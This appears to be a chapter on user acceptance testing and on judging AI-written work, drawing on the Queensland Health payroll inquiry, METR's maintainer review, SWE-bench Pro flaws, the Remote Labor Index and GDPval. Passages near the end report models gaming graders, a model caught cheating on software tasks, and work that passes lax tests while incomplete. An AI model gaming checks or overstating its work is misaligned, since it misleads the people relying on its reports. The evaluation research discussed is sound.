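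It is unclear whether a second model would be a better checker. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, planted 46 faults in three small services. A model starting afresh from the specification caught more of them than the tests written by the agent that built the service, but using a model from another company brought no further gain. None of the planted faults involved misreading the specification, so the study can't settle whether two companies' models would misread it in the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found, partly from multiple-choice questions, that more accurate models agree more often in their mistakes. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that, for programs, stronger models' errors were less correlated. Both found some correlation, so a second model's approval is weaker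 evidence than it would be if the models' errors were independent.

The best reply to the objection is that TiCoder treats the model's tests as evidence only after the user has approved them. The model wrote "Ana, Ana", but the manager rejected it for a reason that did not depend on how the model read her request, so her answer is an independent check on the code. Participants in Fakhoury's study also reported less mental load with two tests than with none, which suggests that the tests do more than shift the effort from one task to another.

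I think this reply works for the questions she is asked, but those questions depend on the model's candidate programs. Suppose all six programs include patients who have cancelled. Every program then gives the same answer to any test about a cancelled appointment, so the test scores 0, TiCoder puts it last, and the manager will probably never see it. TiCoder is good at finding ambiguities that the model resolves differently on different attempts, but poor at finding a mistake the model makes every time. Using several models to write the candidates wouldn't fix this if they made the same mistakes.

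Sion and April propose that, before any code exists, a separate model list what the software must demonstrate and put unresolved points to a person as open questions. One of their examples is whether an administrator may read every user's documents. This could catch the cancelled appointments if the model raised a question about them. Their experiment did not include such lists, so it does not show how well people would answer the questions.

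Using Jackson and Zave's formula, they have a person approve the specification and rely on experience in use to correct false domain assumptions. The manager can decide in a few seconds that one text is enough for Ana, but she won't find out whether it was until Ana's second appointment.

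## User acceptance testing of work done by people

Before the clinic's manager accepts the reminder service, she can have her receptionists try it for a few days. This is user acceptance testing (UAT), which clients relied on long before AI models wrote code. In many software projects, it is the first time anyone outside the supplier's team finds out whether the product is useful.

Advice about acceptance tests is nearly as old as large software projects. W. A. Hosier's 1961 article, which drew on two American air-defence projects of the late 1950s, recommended defining the acceptance tests early enough for programmers to use the planned inputs in their own final checks. Boehm quoted this advice in 1979 beside an example from a student's term paper about a project with no test planning. When the users tried some of the more exotic options during the acceptance test, "everything blew up",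 and the developers then had trouble getting them to believe anything about the system.

Boehm rightly used the example as a warning about poor planning, but it also shows a drawback of Hosier's advice. If the programmers have already run the acceptance inputs and fixed whatever went wrong, the users will probably find no faults with those inputs, and the client will learn little that the programmers could not have told her. The users in the disastrous test found the faults by trying things nobody had prepared for.

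### How a UAT runs

At the clinic, a UAT might go like this.

1. The supplier shows that it has finished its own tests and knows of no serious faults. Otherwise the receptionists will spend their time reporting crashes that a programmer could have found.
2. The manager chooses the users. She might pick a receptionist who has worked there for years and another who started last month. A few patients would be useful too, since they will receive the texts.
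3. The testers prepare scenarios from real work, such as booking a follow-up appointment for someone who is standing at the desk with a crying child.
4. The users work through the scenarios. The testers record whatever goes wrong, remove duplicates and grade the remaining defects by severity.
5. The testers compare the results with exit conditions that the manager and the supplier agreed on before the trial. A common condition is that no defect of the two worst grades remains.
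6. The manager signs for the service, or sends it back.

The grades below come from the test plan for a payroll system at Queensland Health, an Australian state's public health service, as quoted in Chesterman's *Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry* (2013). The clinic examples are invented.

| Grade | Meaning | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 1, showstopper | The whole product or a whole function fails, with no way round it | No texts go out |
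| 2, major | A major function fails, or staff pay comes out wrong | Texts give the wrong time |
| 3, minor | A small part fails, but users can work around it | Reception has to enter double-barrelled surnames by hand |
| 4, cosmetic | Spelling, alignment and the like | The monthly report misspells the clinic's name |

Chesterman, a retired judge, heard evidence that setting the entry and exit conditions in advance is standard practice, so that nobody decides under pressure whether to proceed.

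### Other kinds of acceptance

Testers distinguish UAT from several other trials that often take place at about the same time.

| Kind | Who does it | What they want to know | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| User acceptance | Intended users or stand-ins | Can we do our work with this? | Receptionists handle a morning's bookings |
| Operational acceptance | The people who will keep it running | Can we back it up, restore it and keep it secure? | A technician restores the service after a simulated power cut |
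| Contractual acceptance | Client and supplier | Does it meet the criteria in the contract? | They read the log of 1,000 test messages |
| Regulatory acceptance | A regulator, or someone checking on its behalf | Does it comply with the law? | An auditor checks how the service stores phone numbers |
| Alpha trial | Potential users or independent testers, at the developer's premises | What should the developer fix before wider release? | Receptionists from several clinics try it at the supplier's office |
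| Beta trial | Potential users, at their own premises | What goes wrong in ordinary use? | Three clinics use it for a month before it goes on general sale |

Contractual and regulatory acceptance testing, like certification, is mostly verification. A beta trial comes closest to validation, since real patients receive the texts. But developers usually run alpha and beta trials to get feedback on products they hope to sell to many customers, and the trials don't commit any particular client to accepting the product.

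The American military made a similar division between the supplier's tests and the user's. *Airborne Systems Software Acquisition Engineering Guidebook for Software Testing and Evaluation* (Barry, 1980) describes two categories of test for the Air Force. Contractors performed the first, which for software aimed to show that it met its specification. The command that would use the system, or the Air Force's own test centre, was mainly responsible for the second, which assessed the system's "military utility" where it was meant to operate. This second category was called "operational" testing, but it has more in common with UAT than with the technician's power cut. The guidebook uses "validation" for reviewing whether the assembled system satisfies its design criteria, which is verification in Boehm's sense, even though the guidebook came from Boehm's own company a year after his conference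 paper.

### A scripted scenario and an unscripted one

The simplest exit condition for a UAT is that the product has passed every scenario on a list. The specification is the easiest source of scenarios, but if the testers take them all from there, the UAT only repeats the supplier's verification with different people running the tests.

Suppose the first item on the manager's list is a script in which the receptionist books a test patient for 10:00 on Thursday and checks that a text reaches the test phone within five minutes of 10:00 on Wednesday. The text arrives on time, which adds one appointment to the 1,000 that the automated grader has already checked.

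She doesn't script the next scenario. She asks the receptionist to take the test phone home and treat the reminder as if it came from her own doctor. The receptionist sees the text, remembers that she has to collect her son on Thursday, and replies, "Can't do tomorrow, sorry. Is Friday OK?" Nobody at the clinic sees the reply, because the order didn't mention replies. The service has met its specification, but a real patient would think she had cancelled, and the clinic would keep her slot empty and record a missed appointment.

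The manager and the supplier may disagree about whether this is a defect. The supplier can point out that the clinic never asked for replies and offer to add them for a fee. The manager can answer that a service that loses cancellations isn't much use for reducing missed appointments. If they agree to add replies to the order, the testers can write a script to test them, and running it will be verification.

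The order gets closer to what the clinic needs each time this happens, so the unscripted trial is worth having. It is harder to say when the trial should end. As with rounds of revision, the manager could set a fixed limit, such as two days, or stop after a whole afternoon in which nobody finds anything serious. But the receptionists may find nothing serious only because they aren't trying very hard. A receptionist pretending to be a patient also can't find out how many real patients are unable to leave work.

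Some teams take scripts further by writing automated acceptance tests, which a program runs without users. A typical test has three parts: given an appointment at 10:00 on Thursday, when the clock reaches 10:00 on Wednesday, then the patient receives one text. Agreeing on that wording may involve some validation, because a receptionist who reads "one text" might object that some patients need two. Running the test is verification, and the team can repeat it after every change to the code, which users would soon refuse to do.

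### Evidence on earlier trials

A trial at the end of a project finds problems when they are expensive to fix. Two pieces of research are relevant to whether users can make useful judgements earlier, although neither tested UAT as companies usually practise it.

Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt (1984), in *Prototyping Versus Specifying*, compared seven student teams at the University of California, Los Angeles, that built the same small program. Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage (1995), in *Prototyping and Specifying*, give more details. Each team had ten weeks to write an interactive program for estimating the cost of software projects. Boehm had already published the formulas, so the teams' main task was to design the user interface, which took up about 70% of the code. Four teams wrote requirements and design specifications first. The other three had to build a prototype and try it out by the halfway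 point. Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt then used each finished program and scored it from 0 to 10 on four qualities.

| Average | Specifying (4 teams) | Prototyping (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3,391 | 2,064 |
| Hours of work | 584 | 325 |
| Functionality | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Robustness | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| Ease of use | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Ease of learning | 3.7 | 4.9 |

The teams that wrote a specification did better on functionality and robustness, while the teams that had tried out an early version made programs that were less annoying to use. This is plausible, because a specification can list functions and error messages, but it is much harder to specify that a program should not be annoying.

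These numbers are weak evidence, though, because the study had only seven teams. The prototyping teams were also more experienced, which may explain some of the hours they saved. They averaged 53 months of programming and 18 months of Pascal or a similar language, compared with 36 and 7 months for the other teams. The researchers also judged ease of use themselves, rather than asking customers who had ordered the program.

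Boehm concluded from the results that a mixture of specifying and prototyping was preferable to either alone, although none of the seven teams had been assigned a mixture. Mathiassen and colleagues reported a follow-up at Aalborg University in 1990, in which two teams, five students in total, combined the methods. Their programs averaged 7.2 for functionality, 7.8 for robustness, 7.0 for ease of use and 6.0 for ease of learning. These scores are higher than either group's in Los Angeles, but the Aalborg students had better tools and fewer other courses, and two of the three judges were their supervisors. Mathiassen and colleagues warned against comparing the absolute scores.

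In *Toward preprototype user acceptance testing of new information systems*, Davis and Venkatesh (2004) asked whether users need a prototype to evaluate a new system. In two field experiments that continued after a new system was introduced at work, they compared the judgements of people who had only been told what the system would do with judgements based on trying it. Judgements of usefulness were close in the two cases, and the early ones significantly predicted how much people used the system up to six months after its introduction. Judgements of ease of use were stable and predictive only if people had tried the system.

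If the same holds at the clinic, the manager could describe the reminder service to her receptionists before anyone writes code, and take their opinion of its usefulness seriously. She would need a working version to find out whether they can use the screens. This partly contradicts the idea that users know what they want only when they see it. Davis and Venkatesh also point out that, at work, perceived usefulness generally predicts use much better than ease of use does, so the manager could get the more important answer first, while her order is still easy to change.

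These judgements predict use, which isn't the same as benefit. Use can at least be counted, and *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model*, a study of an e-mail system, measured people's actual use instead of relying only on what they reported. But the receptionists may use the reminder service every day because the manager has told them to, while 120 patients a month still miss their appointments.

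### The Queensland Health payroll

Queensland Health had about 78,000 employees and paid them through LATTICE, an ageing system that its maker no longer supported. IBM contracted to build a replacement, and the parties gave themselves about a month to agree on what it should do. According to Chesterman, IBM came away thinking it had to deliver whatever followed from a strict reading of the agreed scope document, while the State of Queensland thought it would get a system that paid people correctly. If IBM was right, the contract required only verifying the system against that document.

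The State hired a testing firm, KJ Ross and Associates, to run the UAT, which began in January 2009 and went through four phases. The testers recorded 2,422 defects. They found 1,003 in the third phase, including 691 major ones, and 1,007 in the fourth, including 805 major ones and 14 showstoppers. Most of the defects were probably real. IBM argued that the raw counts were misleading, and some defects were duplicates or false alarms, but the test manager put these at about 20%, and IBM's own testing manager put them at about 24% of the major defects.

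Brett Cowan, who managed the fourth phase, ran realistic pay scenarios with help from people who knew the business, and checked whether each produced the right pay. Queensland Health had never agreed that IBM's list of requirements was complete, and told him to ignore it. Cowan called any shortcoming in the system a "defect", whoever was to blame for it, while IBM insisted that the word meant a failure to meet a requirement that the customer had communicated.

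This is the clinic's argument about replies on a much larger scale, and Chesterman sided with the tester. He reasoned that if a scenario ends in the wrong pay, it is no comfort to the customer that somebody left out a requirement. He concluded that tests based only on IBM's list of requirements would have missed very many defects likely to affect pay. IBM agreed to fix the defects that affected net pay, without accepting that the contract obliged it to, and it updated its list along the way, so the tests were adding to the requirements.

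The fourth phase tested fairly well whether the system met the need. The people in charge responded to the bad results by changing the conditions.

| | Condition set in advance | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | No unresolved defects of grade 1 or 2 | The third phase began with numerous grade 2 defects, and the fourth with 11, after officials and IBM had regraded others as minor |
| Exit | No unresolved defects of grade 1 or 2 | In December 2009 a change to the contract allowed grade 2 defects if there was a plan for managing them, and deemed the system to have passed |

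Cowan's final report, in January 2010, recorded 26 known defects in the two most severe grades. The system could not have passed without the change to the contract.

Regrading a defect can be legitimate, because a grade is partly a prediction of how much trouble the defect will cause, and the first prediction may be too pessimistic. IEEE Spectrum's *outstanding success or nightmare payroll system lawsuit may decide* quotes the state's Auditor-General as saying that the project board believed a number of the grade 2 defects had acceptable workarounds and would not make anyone's pay wrong. David Manfield, an expert witness at the inquiry, accepted that a project may regrade defects if it documents the reasons and the board considers them. But the memorandum that recommended the regrading in July 2009 gave no reason except that the parties had agreed. Two months earlier, the board had decided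 to disregard words such as "severities" and "defects" and to discuss only what had to be resolved before launch. Many of the witnesses admitted that they had acted pragmatically or tried to keep to the schedule.

Cowan's report gave the State two options: postpone the launch and test the whole system fully, or launch and accept that there would be many problems, without knowing how many or how bad. Officials chose to launch, mainly because they feared that LATTICE would collapse and leave everyone unpaid. They also expected delay to cost about A$1 million a month, and the project's staff were exhausted. The board approved the launch by telephone at 7 a.m. on 14 March 2010.

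Chesterman thought any rational assessment would have led officials to postpone the launch and look for another way to keep LATTICE going. He was writing with hindsight that the officials didn't have. Janette Jones, a Queensland Health official on the project, thought LATTICE might have lasted another six months, but she expected a delay to stretch to something closer to two years. Her worry was reasonable, but it doesn't explain why nobody properly examined the alternatives.

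The officials could also have had better evidence from a full parallel payroll test, which would have calculated the same pay in the old and new systems and compared the results. Someone had decided against this test early in the project, and Manfield criticised the project for not reconsidering the decision as the defects mounted. The test would have come close to measuring outcomes before any employee depended on the new system, although someone would have had to investigate the differences because LATTICE made mistakes too. The clinic can't run a similar test, because it has no earlier system that shows which patients would have come if they had received a text.

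After the launch, the new system failed to pay many employees and paid even more the wrong amount. IEEE Spectrum remarked that the decision had essentially made the staff beta testers. IBM blamed causes outside the software, but Chesterman found that the software had contributed materially. In the passage quoted in Bright Law's *Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry Report*, he also noted that the launch came about two and a half years later than the contract required. Delimiter's *Anatomy of Qld Health IT disaster* put the estimated total cost at A$1.25 billion, including A$384 million in new funding. Most of the total was for running and repairing the system over several years, so it doesn't measure what the UAT could have saved.

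Ross (2013), writing for the firm that ran the tests, was relieved to have its role on the public record. He quoted the inquiry's conclusion that the preset standards "were lessened or avoided so as to permit implementation".

### Acceptance by silence

In Queensland, the parties at least had to agree that the system had passed, but many software contracts allow acceptance without any such agreement. Under a typical clause, the clinic might have ten working days after delivery to report defects in writing. If it reports none in that time, the service counts as accepted. Suppliers have a fair reason to want this, because otherwise a client could use the software for months and refuse to pay on the grounds that she was still testing it.

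A clause that treats silence as acceptance settles what the parties owe each other. The supplier can send its final invoice, and the clinic may lose the right to reject the work. But silence is weak evidence that the service works well. A manager may not have written because they tested the service and were satisfied, or because they were on holiday. Silence would be stronger evidence if the receptionists had been using the service every day and had an easy way to complain. Even then, the clinic could not count its first month of missed appointments within ten working days.

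Explicit acceptance can also be weak evidence. On 24 April 2009, KJ Ross's auditors warned Queensland's officials of an "unacceptable risk" that IBM had left some requirements untested. About a week later, the State accepted IBM's report on its own tests and declared that the tests matched the list of requirements. Chesterman concluded that this declaration must have been false, because the State had never accepted the list as a full and accurate record of what Queensland Health needed.

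The acceptance still had consequences. When Cowan asked for further system testing, IBM refused, telling him that this testing "has been signed off". At the inquiry, IBM argued that the State's acceptance should be the end of the matter. Chesterman replied that he might have agreed if things had been that simple. But IBM had gone on changing the software for months. Its testing manager said the company had retested the parts it changed and those it expected the changes to affect, but IBM produced no documents to show this. By the launch, the report the State had accepted described an older version of the system.

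## Acceptance of work done by AI

Testers warned Queensland's officials that the payroll system was not ready. A client who receives work from an AI agent may have only an automated grader's result, and must decide how far to trust a pass. Several groups have asked people to judge AI work as they would a colleague's or a contractor's, and some have compared those judgments with a grader's.

### METR's four maintainers

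METR, a non-profit that assesses AI capabilities and risks, published the most direct comparison in March 2026. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from the history of 12 open-source projects. For each problem, an AI agent reads an "issue", such as a bug report, and changes the project's code to resolve it. An automated grader then runs tests on the changed code. In a real project, the author would submit the change as a "pull request", and a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, would review it and decide whether to merge it into the version everyone uses.

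METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library) and one each from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 changes that five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (autumn 2025), had written for 95 issues. The grader had passed 265 of these changes, and METR included 31 that it had failed to check whether it was too strict. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had originally merged. METR did not tell them who had written each change, and asked them to decide as they would at work but to overlook missing tests. The projects' usual automatic checks would not run on such old code, so METR instead told the maintainers that the changes had passed a grader.

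The maintainers accepted 32 of the 47 human changes (68%), although all 47 were already part of their projects. The rejections probably reflect differences of taste between reviewers, or standards that have changed since. METR therefore treated 68% as a full score and divided each model's rate by it. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, the adjusted rate is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%. The grader passes all the human changes, so its rates need no adjustment.

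On this adjusted scale, the maintainers' rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the grader's, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. According to METR, maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

The adjustment may slightly overstate the models' performance. Suppose the maintainers accept 68% of the changes that are as good as the human ones, and none of the others. Then a 34% acceptance rate means that half of a model's changes were that good. But if the maintainers also accept 10% of the others, some of the 34% were accepted by mistake, and the true share is about 41%.

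To test whether maintainers were rejecting changes over minor details, METR counted a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human changes met this standard. The models' scores under it were still roughly half of those the grader gave them. METR also found that the grader's scores had risen faster than the maintainers', by 9.6 points a year, but considered this weak evidence. When it kept only the models that had been the best available on release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so it could easily be zero.

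METR cautions that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise a change after a reviewer comments on it. Better prompting might fix many of the faults, so the study doesn't show that the models were incapable of mergeable work. It covers one benchmark and one way of running the agents, and newer models may do better. But the single attempt is the relevant case for a bounded task, because an agent that stops once the grader passes its work leaves it unrevised, like the work METR's maintainers reviewed.

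### Rejections that better tests would prevent

Not every rejection reveals a need that the tests could never have covered. The maintainers gave a main reason for each one.

| Reason | What was wrong | Could a better check have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality | The change did not resolve the issue, or had bugs | Usually, with a test of the behaviour the issue describes |
| Breaks other code | The change damaged something unrelated | Usually, with more tests of the rest of the project |
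| Code quality | The code was verbose, or ignored the project's conventions | Partly: a program can check written rules of style, but hardly whether code is needlessly hard to follow |

When an issue describes the right behaviour but the tests don't check for it, this is a verification failure. More thorough tests would fix it, and nobody would need to learn more about what the maintainers want.

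Code quality is different because maintainers have to keep working with the code, and issues rarely include requirements for it. Suppose the clinic's agent writes a reminder service that sends every text on time but repeats the same calendar code in nine places. The automated grader passes it. The manager learns of the problem a few months later, when a programmer says that adding replies will take three weeks because he has to change all nine copies. This is a validation gap, because she needed a service that someone could change easily but didn't include that in her order.

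Some complaints about code quality belong with verification. If a project has a written rule for naming functions, code that breaks it departs from a specification, and a program called a linter can detect the violation. METR's maintainers had no linters, so they may have rejected some changes for faults that the usual checks would have caught before human review. The 24 points therefore overstate the validation gap, and METR's text doesn't break them down by reason.

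METR described how the reasons changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed both kinds of review more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more changes that passed the tests without working properly. Claude Opus 4's acceptance rate was hardly higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. It mostly progressed from code that failed the tests to code that worked but was badly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

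Models can get better at meeting a need that the grader doesn't check, and a validation gap in the completion condition doesn't mean the work is bad.

### Checks that reject good work

A grader can also be too strict. METR included 31 failed changes, which covered 27 issues. The maintainers found that the grader had rejected valid work on only one issue (3.7%), but with so few cases the true rate could be nearly 20%.

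OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, found many more problems in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI had recommended it after finding serious flaws in SWE-bench Verified. An automatic filter checked the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. Investigator agents then examined each flagged task several times, with a researcher making the final judgment, and found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five experienced software engineers also reviewed each flagged task separately and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

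Most of the faults were of four kinds. The examples below are invented.

| Fault | An equivalent at the clinic | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict test | The grader insists that each text begin with "Dear", which the order never mentioned | Rejects good work |
| Underspecified prompt | The grader expects a Polish version for some patients, and the agent could not have guessed this | Rejects good work |
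| Low-coverage test | The grader counts the texts but never reads them | Passes incomplete work |
| Misleading prompt | The order says 24 hours, and the grader checks for 48 | Rejects work that follows the order |

Overly strict tests come from the way people build such benchmarks. A programmer who changes an open-source project usually writes tests for her own change, not for every change that would have worked. The benchmark then applies her tests to the work of agents that never saw her solution. As in one of the four cases in the reminder example, their work can meet the need but fail verification because it departs from a specification that nobody showed them.

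OpenAI's 30% and METR's 1 in 27 measure different things. METR counted valid changes that a grader rejected. OpenAI counted tasks with any serious fault, including tests that were too lax, the problem engineers picked most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. People had also screened SWE-bench Verified in advance for tests that would reject valid fixes. Together, the results still make it unsafe to assume that a grader errs in only one direction.

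The best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so at least ten of those 80 points must come from broken tasks. Some of these passes are probably incomplete solutions that passed a lax test. In others, the model may have happened to include the exact detail that a strict test required, which meets the completion condition without doing anything more for the user.

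### The Remote Labor Index

Much commissioned work comes with no tests. When a company orders an advertisement, for example, the usual check is whether the company accepts it. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built around that decision. It contains 240 projects that professionals, mostly freelancers on Upwork, had already completed. Each project includes a brief, the files needed for the job and the work that the professional delivered. The median completion time was 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

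An AI agent gets the brief and files and produces its own version. For each project, three trained evaluators compare this with the professional's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. They may take up to 20 minutes, and average about 11.

Mazeika and colleagues first tried giving the evaluators a list of criteria for each project. They dropped the lists because work could satisfy the criteria and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design. This is good evidence that such work is hard to specify in advance, because the criteria were inadequate even though whoever wrote them could look at a finished example.

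Asking whether a reasonable client would accept the work is much closer to validation than running tests is. But the evaluators stand in for the client, as testers sometimes do in user acceptance testing, and must use the brief and the professional's version to infer what the client wanted. The benchmark also leaves out projects that require talking to the client and projects whose value appears only later, such as improving a website's search ranking. For one included project, an animated advertisement for a tree-care company, the evaluators can judge whether the advertisement looks professional but not whether it will bring in customers.

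Mazeika and colleagues reported that the evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time. That rate is high largely because almost every project failed. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. A separate exercise, in which evaluators chose between two AI versions or called them equal, provides better evidence of agreement. They agreed on 57% of these comparisons, against 33% by chance, and gave directly opposite answers in only about 6%.

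In the early results, many rejections had little to do with unstated needs. Of the AI deliverables, 17.6% had corrupted or unusable files and 35.7% were incomplete, and one video lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. A simple program could have found that. Poor quality, at 45.6%, was the most common problem, and is where a client's judgement matters most. (The categories overlap, so a deliverable could have several problems.)

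Agents have since improved quickly.

| Results from | Best model | Share of projects a reasonable client would accept |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figure of 15.8% comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, gives the same figure. Some reports give 16.1%, including the Center's own newsletter, *AISN #76*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators had judged only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. This fits the numbers, since 35 acceptances out of 218 is 16.1% and 38 out of 240 is 15.8%. The later figure therefore probably includes the missing 22 projects, three of which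 evaluators accepted.

*Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), from the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, has the newest figures. It reproduces the top of the leaderboard for 10 November, where Fable 5.2 was first, far ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 in second (21.3%) and GPT-6 Astra in third (20.8%).

Some of the improvement comes from larger budgets and better tools. At launch each agent could spend at most $30 on a project. By July the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and agents had a Linux computer with over 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise their work. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, an entry in its catalogue of benchmarks, labels the index "Not enough info". Still, a rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year is too large to dismiss as the result of these changes, and a client can buy the same setup.

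### An AI judge in the client's place

Human evaluators are slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace them with an automated judge that simulates the client. The judge, an AI agent, opened both versions of a project in real applications, inspected them and decided whether the client would accept the AI's work. Comparing its decisions with those of human evaluators shows how far it can be trusted.

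The Center used four earlier models to set one cut-off score for all projects, and the judge accepted any work that scored above it. Human evaluators had accepted 3.3% of those models' work, and with this cut-off the judge accepted about 3%. The Center then ran the judge on work by two newer models. The percentages below are the Center's, and the numbers of projects are calculated from them.

| Model | Humans accepted | Automated judge accepted | Judge's wrong acceptances, at least |
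|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 of 240 (6.25%) | 43 (17.9%) | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 of 240 (8.33%) | 45 (18.8%) | 25 |

The last column is a minimum because it assumes that the judge accepted everything the humans accepted. Even so, more than half of the judge's acceptances were wrong by the humans' standard.

According to the Center for AI Safety, the judge failed because assessing such work is itself difficult. One project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and had no textures. To notice this, a judge has to open the model in the right program and examine its geometry. Agents are still weak at using such software, so the judge was likely to miss the same kinds of faults as the agents it was judging.

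This also suggests why the cut-off stopped working. Bad work by the older models may often have looked bad, so a judge could reject it on appearance, but newer models produce bad work that looks good. A cut-off tuned on one generation of models may therefore be too lenient for the next, and nobody will know until people judge the new work themselves.

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human results, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean an identical order). On the most favourable reading of the table, it wrongly accepted about 12% of GPT-5.5's bad work and 11% of Opus 4.8's. These errors raised both scores by roughly the same amount, so each was far too high but the better model stayed ahead. The Center concluded that an automated judge is useful for tracking relative progress but can't replace people in measuring how much work is acceptable.

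A completion condition needs an absolute judgement. The clinic's manager wants to know whether this reminder service is good enough to accept, not which of two models is better. A judge that ranks models well can still be wrong in most of the cases where it rates work as acceptable.

The Center had more success using an AI critic during the work. It had noticed that agents tend to overrate their own output, so after a "worker" agent produced a deliverable, a separate critic opened the files, took screenshots and compared the work with the brief, as a demanding client might. The worker then revised the deliverable, and the cycle repeated until the critic approved the work or the budget ran out. The Center reported that this improved the results but didn't say by how much.

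The critic's approval is a completion condition, and it seems to have been a poor one. Fable 5 used the loop, and human evaluators still rejected 202 of its 240 projects. The Center had chosen the budget so that not too many projects would reach it, so the critic presumably approved many projects that a client would have refused. A critic that finds three of four real faults still improves the work, but if it also decides whether to accept the work, missing the fourth means accepting something it should have rejected.

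The problem probably gets worse when agents learn what AI graders like. In the November 2026 commentary *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not match what the user wants. That is one commentator's impression, but there is more systematic evidence about an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Center's newsletter reports that METR caught it cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same environment.

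Simulated users could also try out a product, as the receptionists did, and one model could play a hundred patients in an afternoon. Wang and colleagues say that research on coding agents needs "scalable models of human users". They also point out that there is hardly any open data on real conversations between people and coding agents, which researchers would need to check whether a simulated user behaves like a real one. A trial with simulated patients, like the one with receptionists, can't show how many real patients are unable to leave work.

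### GDPval and Epoch AI's own jobs

How often people accept AI work depends a good deal on how fully the task is described. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark gives models work from many professions, and experts compare the results with a professional's. *Brief #1* from Windfall Trust reports that raters sided with Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at launch, in 47% of cases, though OpenAI's figure counts ties as well as wins. At about the same time, the best agent scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. Windfall Trust attributes the difference to GDPval's detailed instructions and self-contained tasks, since real freelance briefs leave out a lot.

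That is probably part of the explanation. A detailed instruction puts some of the user's needs into the specification, where a model can meet them without guessing. But the Remote Labor Index also has longer projects and many more kinds of file, including 3D models and video, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the instructions.

OpenAI also has an automated grader for GDPval. It agrees with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agree with each other, and OpenAI calls it "not a full substitute for industry expert graders". A grader that usually agrees with humans can still badly misstate a model's overall score if its errors don't cancel out. The Remote Labor Index's judge erred mostly in one direction. It could have agreed with the humans on as many as 212 of GPT-5.5's 240 projects, or 88%, while making the model look almost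 three times as good as it was.

OpenAI now has an internal successor to GDPval, called GDPval v2, with longer projects from consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on GDPval v2 than the model's predecessor. This is a relative result, and a client would need the absolute score.

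In autumn 2026, Epoch AI tested models on its own kind of work, whose purpose the judges knew first-hand. The institute gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, judged the work by the standards they expect of human staff. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the points on average. In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of six models, including the two newest, met the institute's standard for employees.

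A research article with sound data and clear prose but a wrong conclusion may earn most of the points and still be unpublishable, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that Epoch AI could use 65% of the work. Epoch AI's tasks also require a worker to gather context, which a freelancer's brief at least partly supplies. Eleven tasks at one unusual employer are a small sample, but the people judging them had a use for the results, unlike METR's maintainers and the Remote Labor Index's evaluators.

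### Changes that no second person reviewed

In all of these studies, the researchers had arranged for someone to look at the work. In ordinary use, people often merge an agent's code without a second person reviewing it. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) examined 230 pull requests by AI agents that public projects merged between 7 May and 5 June 2026. It included only projects that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten "stars", which are GitHub users' bookmarks. In 44.3% of cases, no human other than the author had left a review.

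| Agent | Merged changes with a human reviewer | Median time to merge | Share of all its pull requests that projects merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 87.5% | 4.3 hours | 66.4% |
| GitHub Copilot | 78.3% | 43 minutes | 80.5% |
| Devin | 41.7% | 17 minutes | 61.3% |
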